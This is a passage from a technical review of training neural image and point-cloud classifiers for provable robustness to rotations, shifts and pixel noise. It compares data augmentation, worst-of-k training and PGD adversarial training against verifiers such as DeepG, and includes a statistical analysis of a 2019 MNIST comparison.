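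With $k=1$ this is plain augmentation, and as $k$ grows it approaches the worst case. With ten draws, the chance of hitting the 0.6-degree window in each pass is about 10% instead of 1%, and a draw that hits it alone determines that picture's contribution to the training step. Using ten extra runs without a gradient and one with a gradient made training roughly six times slower. Accuracy against the grid rose by another 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 points on ImageNet, while the ImageNet network's accuracy on untransformed pictures stayed at 76%.

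Engstrom's group also had the trained network classify several randomly transformed copies of each input image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and took the most frequent class. For most images, only a small part of the grid causes errors, so the correctly classified copies can outvote a misclassified one. Voting raised the augmented CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 58.9% to 69.7%. Combined with worst-of-10 training on the wider range, it reached 81.5%, and the best ImageNet result was 56.5%. However, voting lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

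Voting is of little use for a deterministic proof because the result depends on random draws. The proof would have to show that no draw can produce a wrong majority. This is guaranteed if the network correctly classifies every copy that could be drawn, but in that case voting is unnecessary.

### Why gradient search fails on angles

PGD's gradient search for pixel noise can in principle also search over the angle and the two shifts. Engstrom's group ran it for 200 steps per picture, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 20.1% under ten random draws and 2.8% under the grid search. The augmented network's accuracy under the same three attacks was 85.9%, 79.9% and 58.9%, respectively.

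The group plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual pictures to see why. The plots show many low peaks, and a search that climbs from a random starting point stops at the nearest one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move. The angles that fool a network on a given picture often form several separate intervals. Earlier work on pixel noise, by contrast, had found that searches from different starting points end at peaks of similar height, so the starting point matters little.

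A grid search avoids these problems, and it is feasible with only three parameters. It would be infeasible for pixel noise, since trying just two values for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit would produce $2^{784}$ images. Even with three parameters, running a grid search for every image in every training pass would multiply the computation by a factor in the hundreds, so the group used ten random draws instead.

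The ManiFool algorithm, from *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), uses gradients, and adversarial training with it made networks more invariant to geometric transformations. Engstrom's group judged the gain smaller than that from worst-of-10 training and attributed the difference to the uneven loss. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced gradients with a global search that finds the worst combination of transformations for a large ImageNet network in a few seconds on average. Although fast for an analysis, this search would be slow in a training loop that processes each picture a hundred times.

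### Matching the training to the property

The training range should be at least as wide as the range in the proof, and somewhat wider seems better. An angle at the edge of the training range has training examples on only one side, which may be why the wider range gained 1 to 3 points against the grid in all three augmented networks. A wider range does not always help, however. With worst-of-10 training, it gained less on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and lost 2.5 points on ImageNet.

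The type of transformation matters more. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 includes random cropping, which amounts to small shifts. When Engstrom's group removed it, accuracy against the worst shift fell from 66.2% to 46.1%, while accuracy against the worst rotation fell only from 24.7% to 18.3%. Training on shifts therefore helped a little against rotations, but far less than augmentation with both transformations, which reached 76.3%.

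Padding is easy to overlook, because training software and verifier may each have their own default. The group trained CIFAR-10 networks with black padding or with mirrored borders and attacked them with both:

| Padding in training | Grid attack with black padding | Grid attack with mirrored padding |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Mirrored | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Each at random | 57.0 | 52.6 |

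A mismatch between the padding used in training and the padding in the property made results 12 to 19 points worse. Alternating between the two paddings during training nearly matched the better result in each column, so it is a sensible precaution when the padding in the final property has not been decided.

The group did not test a mismatch in interpolation, but it would probably cause similar trouble. When a sharp edge between black and white shifts by half a pixel, bilinear interpolation produces a grey pixel of 0.5, while copying the nearest pixel produces 0 or 1. Training images made by copying therefore lack the blurred edges that are common in the verifier's set.

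None of these choices makes an augmented network robust to pixel noise. Training on pixel noise doesn't replace them either, since the group's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was only 6% accurate against the grid.

### Point clouds

All the figures so far come from attacks. The evidence on certificates comes from a neighbouring field, the classification of point clouds, which are lists of points in space that describe an object's surface. A deformation moves the points directly, so there are no pixels to interpolate.

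In *3DeformRS*, Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) trained PointNet++ and DGCNN with each of four augmentations: rotation about the z axis, rotation about all three axes, shifts, and twisting. Each augmentation markedly raised certified accuracy against the deformation used in training and changed accuracy on undeformed objects by less than 1.5 percentage points. Training on twisted objects also helped against rotation. The two deformations are closely related, since twisting about the z axis rotates each point by an angle proportional to its height.

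Robustness to one transformation does not always transfer to others, however. A third network, PointNet, was trained with rotations about the z axis and had the largest average certified radius of four networks for that rotation, 2.64 radians. When a rotation about the x axis was added, its radius was 0.31, the smallest of the four. Some of this may be due to PointNet itself, which was also the least accurate of the four on undeformed objects.

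These certificates are probabilistic. The method classifies 1,000 randomly deformed copies of an object and takes a vote. If the deformation has one parameter, drawn uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and the two leading classes have true vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the winner cannot change under any further deformation of size up to

$$\lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

With random rotations of up to 30 degrees and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 24 degrees. The shares are estimated from a thousand randomly deformed copies, so each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001. The certificate covers the vote, not the network's answer on a single object. Augmentation suits this kind of certificate unusually well because it trains for average performance over random deformations, and a vote share is such an average. The gains are therefore little evidence that augmentation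 helps with proofs that must hold at the worst point.

### Correct answers with loose bounds

Pérez's group also ran 3DCertify, which extends DeepG to point clouds and gives deterministic proofs, on PointNet networks trained with random rotations about the z axis. For a small version with 64 points per object and an improved treatment of one type of layer, 3DCertify proved 96% of the correctly classified objects robust to z-axis rotations of up to 60 degrees. For rotations about the x axis, which the augmentation had left out, it proved 54% robust at 15 degrees. So augmentation alone can be enough for deterministic proofs, at least for small inputs.

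3DCertify proved robustness to z-rotations of 3 degrees for 97.5% of objects with 16 points each, but for only 37.1% with 1,024 points. The probabilistic method certified 98.8% and 100% for the same networks. The two methods' results are not strictly comparable, because a vote can hide errors of the underlying network. Still, 3DCertify's low result at 1,024 points is probably due to loose bounds, since a network trained on z-rotations is unlikely to fail at 3 degrees on most objects.

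A driving experiment by Yang's group supports the same conclusion for images. They trained a network to predict a steering angle from a road photograph, using random rotations of up to 2 degrees as augmentation. Its average error on ordinary photographs was 6 degrees. They then verified it over the same 2 degrees with FGV, splitting the range so finely that the average pixel interval was less than 0.001 wide. The certified steering angles still spanned 180 degrees, from hard left to hard right, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. Training a network of the same design on the verifier's bounds reduced the span to 5.4 degrees under the same verifier.

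With enclosures this small, the looseness must arise mainly inside the network. Training with augmentation does not penalize it. For example, if two pixels have equal values in every transformed picture, a neuron that multiplies one by 50 and the other by −50 always outputs 0. Weights of 0 would give the same output and therefore the same loss. But if each pixel has an interval 0.001 wide, interval arithmetic gives the neuron an interval 0.1 wide with weights of 50 and −50, compared with zero width if both weights are 0. Later layers can widen the 0.1 interval further.

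A more precise verifier recovers part of this loss. Cohen and colleagues compared verifiers on a network with no specific training for geometric robustness, using Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. FGV proved at most 10% of the pictures robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees before it ran out of memory, and Super-DeepG proved 18%. The network classified 59% of the unrotated pictures correctly, so most of the correctly classified pictures still had no proof of robustness.

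Recent work has not changed this conclusion. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) still treats augmented training as a core baseline that is hard to beat, but it measures accuracy on transformed test images without proving anything about them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks whose design limits how fast their scores can change, reports that adding artificially generated images raises certified accuracy by up to 8 points, with diminishing returns as more are added. These images are new rather than transformed, and the certificates cover pixel noise. The results suggest that extra data improves certified accuracy when something else already keeps the bounds tight, which augmentation alone does not do.

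## Training on worst-case pixel noise

Noise that changes pixels independently exposes weaknesses that augmentation misses, such as the neuron with weights of 50 and −50. Noise with a radius of 0.1 can raise one of that neuron's pixels by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1, which shifts the output by 10. If that shift causes errors, training on the most harmful noise will push the weights toward zero.

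### The objective and the search

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, give the objective of this kind of training. In the notation used so far, with radius $r$, noise $\delta$ and $n$ pixels, it is

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\max_{\delta\in[-r,r]^n}\;\ell(f(x+\delta),\,c).$$

This is the worst-case objective for transformations with pixel noise in place of the angle or shift. PGD approximates the inner maximum by following gradients. For each training picture $x$ with correct class $c$, it works as follows:

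1. Draw a random number between $-r$ and $r$ for every pixel and add it to the picture.
2. Run the network on the noisy picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Raise every pixel with a positive gradient by a fixed step $s$, and lower every pixel with a negative gradient by $s$.
4. If a pixel is now more than $r$ from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
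5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Change the network's weights by a small step that lowers the loss on the final noisy picture, with $c$ as its label.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which $\Pi$ stands for the projection:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + s\cdot\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x^{(t)}),c\big)\Big).$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient because the radius limits each pixel separately. A pixel that affects the loss weakly can move as far as one that affects it strongly, so there is no reason to move it less.

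Two pixels are enough to follow the search. Suppose the picture is $(0.50, 0.30)$, the radius is 0.10, the step is 0.04, and the correct class leads its only rival by

$$x_2 - \max(0,\,x_1-0.5) - 6\max(0,\,0.45-x_1).$$

The loss rises as this lead falls. One run of PGD might go like this:

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Random start | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
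| After the first step | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Second step, before projection | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Second step, after projection | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Further steps change nothing, because the projection returns both pixels to the same values. The lead is still positive, so the search has found no error, although the network gives the wrong answer at $(0.40, 0.20)$, where the lead is −0.10. PGD reaches that point only if the random start puts pixel 1 below 0.45, which happens in a quarter of runs. A search that always began at the original picture, as in the version that Carlini and colleagues describe, would never find it.

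For MNIST, Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 40 steps of 0.005, just enough for a pixel to move from one end of its permitted interval to the other. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 2/255, or about 0.008, and 7 steps of 0.002. Each step requires running the network and computing a gradient, which slows training. On MNIST, one pass through the training data took 16.6 seconds with PGD and augmentation, compared with 1.5 seconds with augmentation alone.

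The missed error in the example also explains why PGD training proves nothing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, place PGD and verifiers on opposite sides of the true worst case:

$$\text{loss found by PGD} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{loss computed from a verifier's bound}.$$

PGD training lowers the left-hand side, but the middle term can stay high. In the two-pixel example, PGD found a lead of 0.10, while the true smallest lead is −0.10 and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.20. Only the interval bound could support a proof of robustness, and here it correctly does not, because the true smallest lead is negative.

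### Why a proof may become easier

In a network with a single linear layer, the PGD loss and the verifier's bound measure the same thing. If the lead is $w^\top x + b$, the most harmful noise lowers every pixel with a positive weight by $r$ and raises every pixel with a negative weight by $r$. The lead falls by

$$r\sum_i |w_i|,$$

which is exactly the half-width that interval arithmetic calculates. Training against this noise therefore shrinks the quantity that makes interval bounds wide.

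In networks with more layers, a low PGD loss doesn't guarantee tight bounds, because PGD changes only the pixels. If two hidden neurons respond identically to every pixel change, a later neuron can still combine them with weights of 50 and −50, which loosens the bounds without raising the PGD loss. PGD training should therefore tighten the bounds less in deep networks than in shallow ones.

To keep the loss low on noisy pictures, the network also needs a larger lead on the original picture or scores that react less to pixel changes. If the lead is $m$ and falls by at most $L$ per unit of noise, no noise with a radius below $m/L$ can change the answer. For example, with a lead of 2 and $L = 10$, the answer can't change at any radius below 0.2. A larger remaining lead can also still allow a proof when the verifier is imprecise. If the verifier's lower bound on the lead is 0.5 too low, it can't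 prove robustness when the true smallest lead is 0.3, but it can when the true smallest lead is 0.8.

The ReLU units matter too. A unit is stable over a set of pictures if its input keeps the same sign throughout the set, and unstable if the sign can change. Suppose that noise moves the input $z$ of one unit anywhere between −1 and 2, and that the correct class leads by

$$0.2 + \max(0,z) - \tfrac{z}{2}.$$

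The true lead equals $0.2 + |z|/2$, so it never falls below 0.2. If a verifier replaces $\max(0,z)$ with the lower line $z$, the lead becomes $0.2 + z/2$, which is −0.3 at $z=-1$. If it uses the line 0 instead, the lead becomes $0.2 - z/2$, which is −0.8 at $z=2$. The better bound, −0.3, is 0.5 below the true minimum, so the proof fails because of one unstable unit.

Either of two changes to the network would make this proof succeed. If the unit reacted less to noise, so that $z$ stayed between −0.2 and 0.4, the first line would give a bound of 0.1. If the unit's input shifted up to range from 0.5 to 3.5, the unit would be stable, so the verifier would need no approximation and the bound would be the exact value, 0.45.

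The verifier can also treat the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ separately. Each case is linear and gives the exact bound of 0.2. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, describe how leading verifiers use this method, called branching, when their first bounds are too loose. The number of cases can double with every unstable unit, so twenty units can produce about a million cases.

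*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng et al., 2018) measured how weight sparsity and ReLU stability affect verification. Setting more weights to zero made some intractable verification problems tractable, and making more ReLUs stable then sped up verification by another factor of 4 to 13. Xiao's group added a term to the training objective to encourage stability. The PGD objective has no such term, so any gain in stability would be a side effect.

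Carlini's group tested for this side effect on two small MNIST networks, one trained with PGD and one without. They counted the ReLUs that switched on or off between a picture and the misclassified version their method found, and saw no statistically significant difference between the networks. This is evidence against the idea that PGD-trained networks are easier to verify because fewer units switch. The evidence is not conclusive, because the misclassified versions were about four times as far from the original for the PGD-trained network, so that network could still have fewer switches within a fixed radius.

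### Proofs for PGD-trained networks

The same experiment provides the clearest evidence that PGD training creates robustness that a verifier can confirm. Carlini's group used Reluplex, an exact verifier, to find the smallest noise radius at which noise could make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They tested ten MNIST digits with all nine wrong classes for each, or 90 cases. They used networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons because exact verification is so slow.

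In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, PGD training raised the average smallest radius from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but the radius shrank in 7 of them, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases may be unrepresentative. Across all 90 cases, using the best upper limit found wherever Reluplex ran out of time, the averages are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3.

PGD training also made verification easier. Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 cases on the PGD-trained network and 38 on the ordinary one. The group had expected the opposite because the search for the smallest radius had to cover a longer distance. They could not explain the result.

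Results for larger networks were much less favourable. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, PGD training cut the error rate under attack from 52.9% to 4.7%. But the verifier could not prove any image robust, so its upper bound on the error rate was 100%, the same as for the ordinary network. Results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 were similar. The group obtained useful bounds for PGD-trained networks only after switching to smaller, fully connected ones and adding a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. These bounds were still weaker than those for networks that used a verifier during training.

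Those results reflect the verifiers of 2018 as well as the networks. Liu and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a much stronger verifier that combines linear bounds with branching, on 1,000 MNIST pictures with a limit of 120 seconds for each. They trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3 and then verified at three radii. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network with 0.16 million parameters and a large one with 1.9 million, in percent:

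| Network | Radius in the proof | Correct under attack | Proved robust | Stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 84.7 |
| Small | 0.2 | 91.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| Small | 0.3 | 83.3 | 35.5 | 40.7 |
| Large | 0.1 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
| Large | 0.2 | 95.5 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Large | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The large network withstands attacks better than the small one at every radius, but it is harder to verify. At a radius of 0.2, the attack fails on more than 95% of images, yet the verifier can prove almost none of them robust. The share of stable ReLUs falls from 69% to 10% between the first two radii, which is consistent with the explanation that branching becomes infeasible when too many ReLUs are unstable.

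Liu's group concludes that adversarial training typically makes networks more robust without making them easier to verify. Their MNIST results do not show this, because they include no ordinarily trained network for comparison. The results do show that verifiability declines quickly as the radius grows, much faster than robustness against attack does.

They added a term to the loss that rewards each layer for responding similarly to a picture and its noisy version. Combined with PGD, this raised the large network's share of proofs at a radius of 0.2 from 0.2% to 83.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The large network was evidently capable of provable robustness at that radius, but PGD training alone had not produced it. At the same radius, the term lowered the small network's share of proofs by 10 points and its clean accuracy by 3.9 points.

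A more recent comparison does include an ordinary network. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, verified one network trained without any defence and two trained with PGD, at radii of 0.1 and 0.3. They considered only pictures that the networks classified correctly, so the figures are certified shares, in percent:

| Training | Proof at radius 0.001 | Proof at radius 0.01 | Proof at radius 0.04 |
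|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 89 | 17 |
| PGD, radius 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 29 |
| PGD, radius 0.3 | 100 | 99 | 87 |

PGD training made these networks easier to certify, but large gains required a training radius far larger than the radius in the proof. At a proof radius of 0.04, training at 2.5 times that radius added 12 points, while training at 7.5 times added 70. Liu's results fit the same pattern, with many proofs at a third of the training radius and few or none at the full radius. A likely reason is that the extra robustness compensates for the verifier's loose bounds.

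### Choosing the radius

For image transformations, the noise has to cover the slack in the verifier's enclosure of the transformed images. A natural way to choose the radius is to measure that slack. This is an inference from the results above and from the interval widths that Yang's group measured. That group did the reverse, starting from noise levels customary in the field and adjusting the split size until the pixel intervals had similar widths.

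The measurement needs no training and takes less than a minute. Yang's group drew ten random parameter settings from the transformation range, computed the pixel intervals for a small split around each one, and noted the widest interval in every training picture. They then averaged these maxima. For the splits used in their proofs, the widths were as follows:

| Transformation range | Average width | Widest in a picture, on average | Half the widest |
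|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 0.022 | 0.181 | 0.091 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| MNIST, shearing, rotation, scaling and contrast of 2 (° or %), brightness 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 0.00005 | 0.00017 | 0.00009 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 0.0045 | 0.0142 | 0.0071 |
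| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 0.0064 | 0.0126 | 0.0063 |

Noise with radius $r$ lets a pixel vary over an interval of width $2r$, so the radius should be at least half the width of the widest interval. For MNIST shifts, with splits of 0.05 pixels in each direction, that is about 0.09. This radius is enough only if the noise is centred on the middle of each interval. A randomly transformed training image can have a pixel at one end of its interval, and covering the other end would then take a radius equal to the full width, about 0.18.

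The customary radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.008 for CIFAR-10 exceed half the widest interval in every row but one. Yang's group had fitted the intervals to customary noise levels, so this does not independently confirm that the radii are the right size.

Covering the slack may not be enough, because bounds become looser inside the network. Yang's group trained networks with PGD and augmentation at the usual radii and verified them with FGV. On MNIST shifts, where the radius was only 1.1 times half the widest interval, FGV proved none of the images robust. On CIFAR-10 rotations, where the radius was about 90 times half the widest interval, it proved 38.8% robust. The two tests differ in dataset, network and transformation, so they are weak evidence that this ratio matters, but they agree with the results for pure pixel noise, where a training radius several times larger than the proof radius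 worked best.

Raising the radius cannot always produce a large ratio. Three times 0.18 is 0.54, which exceeds 0.5, the limit for any useful radius. Large radii also make the task harder to learn. In experiments by Dvijotham's group, PGD training at a radius of 0.03 raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 26% to 39%. The other way to increase the ratio is to use smaller splits. Halving the splits for MNIST shifts to 0.025 pixels would reduce half the widest interval to roughly 0.045, but would require 25,600 verifier runs per picture instead of 6,400.

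A verifier that uses linear constraints needs a smaller training radius, because only the band between the lower and upper bounds at a fixed angle or shift matters. DeepG's average band of 0.010 for rotation with scaling would call for a radius of half that, 0.005, which is a twentieth of the usual MNIST radius. The widest band in an image would be a safer guide than the average, though.

A single radius fits any of these enclosures poorly because some pixels have much wider intervals than others. In the MNIST shifts, the widest interval is about eight times the average, so a radius that covers the pixels along a pen stroke adds far more noise than necessary to the rest of the picture. PGD could instead limit each pixel to its own interval, but the enclosure would then have to be computed for every batch. DeepG is far too slow for that, so training would need a verifier as fast as FGV.

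## Using both methods together

A single training loop can combine both methods. It applies a random transformation to each training image, uses PGD to search for an adversarial perturbation of the transformed image, and trains the network on the result.

### The combined algorithm

Let $B'$ be the training range and $r$ the noise radius. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct classes.
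2. For each picture $x$, draw parameters $\kappa$ at random from $B'$ and compute the transformed picture $g_x(\kappa)$.
3. Add a random number between $-r$ and $r$ to every pixel of the transformed picture.
4. Run the PGD search from there, moving any pixel that strays more than $r$ from its value in the transformed picture back to the limit.
5. Change the network's weights by a small step that lowers the loss on the final picture, with the original class as its label.

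Over many batches, this procedure looks for a network that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\kappa\sim U(B')}\;\max_{\delta\in[-r,r]^n}\;\ell\big(f(g_x(\kappa)+\delta),\,c\big).$$

The formula takes the worst case over noise but averages over transformations, so, like augmentation alone, it is weak at angles and shifts that are rarely drawn. Drawing $k$ transformations and keeping the one with the highest loss before the noise search would reduce this weakness but require more runs.

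PGD noise should be added after the transformation, because interpolation weakens it. If two neighbouring pixels carry noise of +0.1 and −0.1, a shift of half a pixel blends them and the noise cancels. The slack in the verifier's enclosure also surrounds the transformed picture and is not interpolated afterwards. The PGD search must also measure its radius from the transformed picture. A shift can turn a black pixel white, and projecting every pixel back to within 0.1 of its original value would undo the shift.

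Balunovic and colleagues used both augmentation and PGD training for all ten networks in their main results. The main text of their paper gives neither the noise radius nor the number of PGD steps. The instructions for their published code, SRI Lab's *DeepG*, cover the settings for verification, such as the number of splits and the tolerance, but not those for training. Anyone repeating the experiment from these descriptions therefore has to choose a radius and a number of steps. Yang's group used a radius of 0.1 and 40 steps for MNIST, which would be a reasonable start.

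### The comparison of 2019

Most of the evidence that the combination helps comes from one experiment. Balunovic's group trained the same three-layer, 9,618-neuron MNIST network in six ways, then tried to prove each version robust to shifts of up to 2 pixels horizontally and vertically. Augmentation used shifts of up to 4 pixels, so only about a quarter of the random shifts fell within the range they tried to verify. Two of the six versions used DiffAI, which trains a network on bounds that a verifier computes for noisy images.

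As in its other tests, the group took 100 test pictures and attacked each correctly classified one with 100 random shifts. All figures in the table are percentages. The undecided column is for DeepG and is calculated by subtraction. The last column shows the percentage proved robust using interval bounds on the pixels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Broken by the attack | Undecided | Certified share, DeepG | Certified share, intervals |
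|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 4.0 | 49.5 | 46.5 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 98.9 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| DiffAI | 98.4 | 51.0 | 32.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 42.0 |

The percentages fit whole numbers of pictures if the network trained with augmentation alone and the one trained with PGD alone each got 99 of the 100 right, and the other four got all 100 right. In that case, DeepG proved 12, 46, 20, 17, 77 and 66 pictures robust, in the order of the table. Each certified accuracy is within half a percentage point of the corresponding certified share.

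Balunovic and colleagues conclude that PGD with augmentation gives the highest accuracy and the most certified images. Compared with augmentation alone, its certification rate is 30 points higher. Its accuracy is only 0.1 points higher, which is too small a difference to mean much even on the full test set of 10,000 images.

That lead depends on the linear constraints. With interval bounds, PGD with augmentation yielded no proofs, which matches the FGV result for Yang's network. Only DiffAI with augmentation gave a useful number of proofs with them.

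### Where the extra proofs come from

Data augmentation cuts the share of images that the attack breaks from 52% to 4%. However, many of the images on which the attack now fails cannot be verified as robust, so the undecided share rises from 36% to 49.5%. Adding PGD training to augmentation lowers the undecided share to 22% and removes most of the few remaining successful attacks.

These figures suggest that augmentation removes errors and PGD training makes the remaining pictures provably robust, but the counts only partly fit this explanation. The next table covers only the pictures that withstood the attack and gives the share of them that DeepG proved robust.

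| | Without PGD | With PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 12 of 48 (25%) | 20 of 54 (37%) |
| With augmentation | 46 of 95 (48%) | 77 of 99 (78%) |

PGD training raises the share in both rows, as expected. Augmentation also raises it, from 25% to 48% without PGD, so it does more than remove the errors that the attack can find. This is probably because augmentation increases the correct class's lead on shifted pictures, so verification can tolerate a looser bound.

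The two methods can succeed together where each fails alone. Suppose the smallest lead on a picture is 0.3 and the verifier's bound is 0.8 too low, which gives a bound of −0.5. If augmentation raises the lead to 0.7, the bound is −0.1 and the proof still fails. If PGD training instead cuts the verifier's error to 0.5, the bound is −0.2 and the proof also fails. With both changes, the bound is 0.2 and the picture is certified. The two improvements add up in the bound, but the number of certified pictures doesn't change until the bound rises above zero.

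The attack is weak, so another explanation is possible. Engstrom and colleagues found that a few random draws are usually enough to fool a network, but their grid search showed that random draws can still miss small patches of errors. A patch 0.4 pixels wide and high covers 1% of the permitted shifts, and 100 random draws miss it 37% of the time. They miss a patch with three times the area about 5% of the time.

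The augmented network may therefore be wrong on small patches of shifts for some of its 49 undecided pictures. PGD training may have removed such patches, in which case part of the 30-point gain reflects a more robust network and part reflects tighter bounds. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. A finer search for errors would reduce the uncertainty by finding more of these patches, and a more precise verifier would reduce it by proving that more of the pictures have none. The distinction matters less to users, because a proof is equally valid whichever effect made it possible.

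### Testing for an interaction

Augmentation alone adds 34.5 points to the certified share of the ordinary network, and PGD training alone adds 8.2 points. Combining them brings the certified share to 77.0%, 22 points above the 54.7% it would reach if the gains simply added up. This looks like strong evidence that each method makes the other more effective.

Sampling error doesn't explain this excess. If we treat the four rates as independent samples of about 100 pictures each, the excess has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% range of roughly 6 to 39 points. Measured by the number of pictures, using both methods together gains more than the sum of the gains from using each alone.

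Adding percentages is a questionable test, though, because a gain of eight points means something different near 10% than near 50%. A common alternative is to compare odds, the number of images with a proof divided by the number without one. The odds are 12/88 for the ordinary network, 46/53 with augmentation and 20/79 with PGD training. Augmentation therefore multiplies the odds by 6.4 and PGD training by 1.9. If combining the methods multiplied the odds by both factors, they would be 1.61, which is a certified share of about 62%.

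The observed odds are 77/23, or 3.3, about 2.1 times the prediction. On the logarithmic scale, where odds ratios have roughly normal errors, the excess is

$$\ln\frac{77}{23}-\ln\frac{46}{53}-\ln\frac{20}{79}+\ln\frac{12}{88}\approx 0.73,$$

with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{77}+\tfrac{1}{23}+\tfrac{1}{46}+\tfrac{1}{53}+\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{79}+\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{88}}\approx 0.50.$$

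The 95% range for the factor of 2.1 therefore runs from about 0.8 to 5.6. It includes 1, which would mean no interaction.

A third rule multiplies the rates themselves. Augmentation raises the certified share by a factor of 3.9 and PGD training by a factor of 1.7, which together would take 12% to 78%. The same rules also apply to DiffAI:

| Rule | Prediction for PGD and augmentation | Prediction for DiffAI and augmentation |
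|---|---|---|
| Add the gains in points | 54.7 | 51.5 |
| Multiply the odds | 61.7 | 56.6 |
| Multiply the rates | 78.2 | 65.8 |
| Observed | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Multiplying the rates gives a prediction within about a point of the result in both cases. This would make sense if a proof required two independent conditions and each method improved only one of them. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two predictions share the rates for ordinary training and augmentation, and the 12% rate is uncertain by about 3 points, or a quarter of its value. The earlier breakdown also showed that augmentation doesn't act on errors alone. The rule can't hold in general, because it would predict more than 100% if the starting rates were higher.

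Whether the two methods interact thus depends on the scale. Someone who wants more certified images has good reason to use both, since PGD training gained 30 points with augmentation and only 8 without it. The data don't show that one method changes how the other works inside the network.

### What 100 pictures can rank

These are the approximate standard errors of the certified shares:

| Training | Certified share | Standard error |
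|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Augmentation | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 4.0 |
| DiffAI | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| PGD and augmentation | 77.0 | 4.2 |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 66.0 | 4.7 |

Combining the two methods beats augmentation alone by 30.5 points, with a standard error of 6.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in which pictures were chosen. The gain from PGD training alone is much less certain, at 8.2 points with a standard error of 5.2.

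The ranking of the top two methods is also uncertain. PGD with augmentation leads DiffAI with augmentation by 11 points, with a standard error of about 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 23 points. If the true rates were 77% and 66%, an experiment with independent samples would need about 260 pictures per network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If the group used the same 100 pictures for both networks, results for individual pictures would allow a sharper, paired test, which looks only at the pictures that DeepG proved robust for one network and not for the other. If the 77 pictures include all 66, the count is 11 to 0, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in a thousand times. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, the count is 34 to 23, and chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The difference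 would be significant at the usual 5% level if DeepG proved at most 7 pictures robust only for the DiffAI network.

SRI Lab has published a trained MNIST network for the 2-pixel shifts and DeepG's constraints for 100 pictures, which together make up much of the material for this test. The constraints depend on the picture and the transformation range but not on the network, so they would work for any of the six versions. The published instructions list only one network for this experiment, so the test would also need the DiffAI network or a newly trained copy.

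The standard errors above cover only the choice of test pictures, so testing on more pictures would still leave some uncertainty. The table has results for only one network per method, and retraining a network from different random starting weights can change the number of proofs. A firm ranking would need several training runs per method and equally careful tuning of the noise radius for PGD and DiffAI.

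### Evidence that the two kinds of robustness conflict

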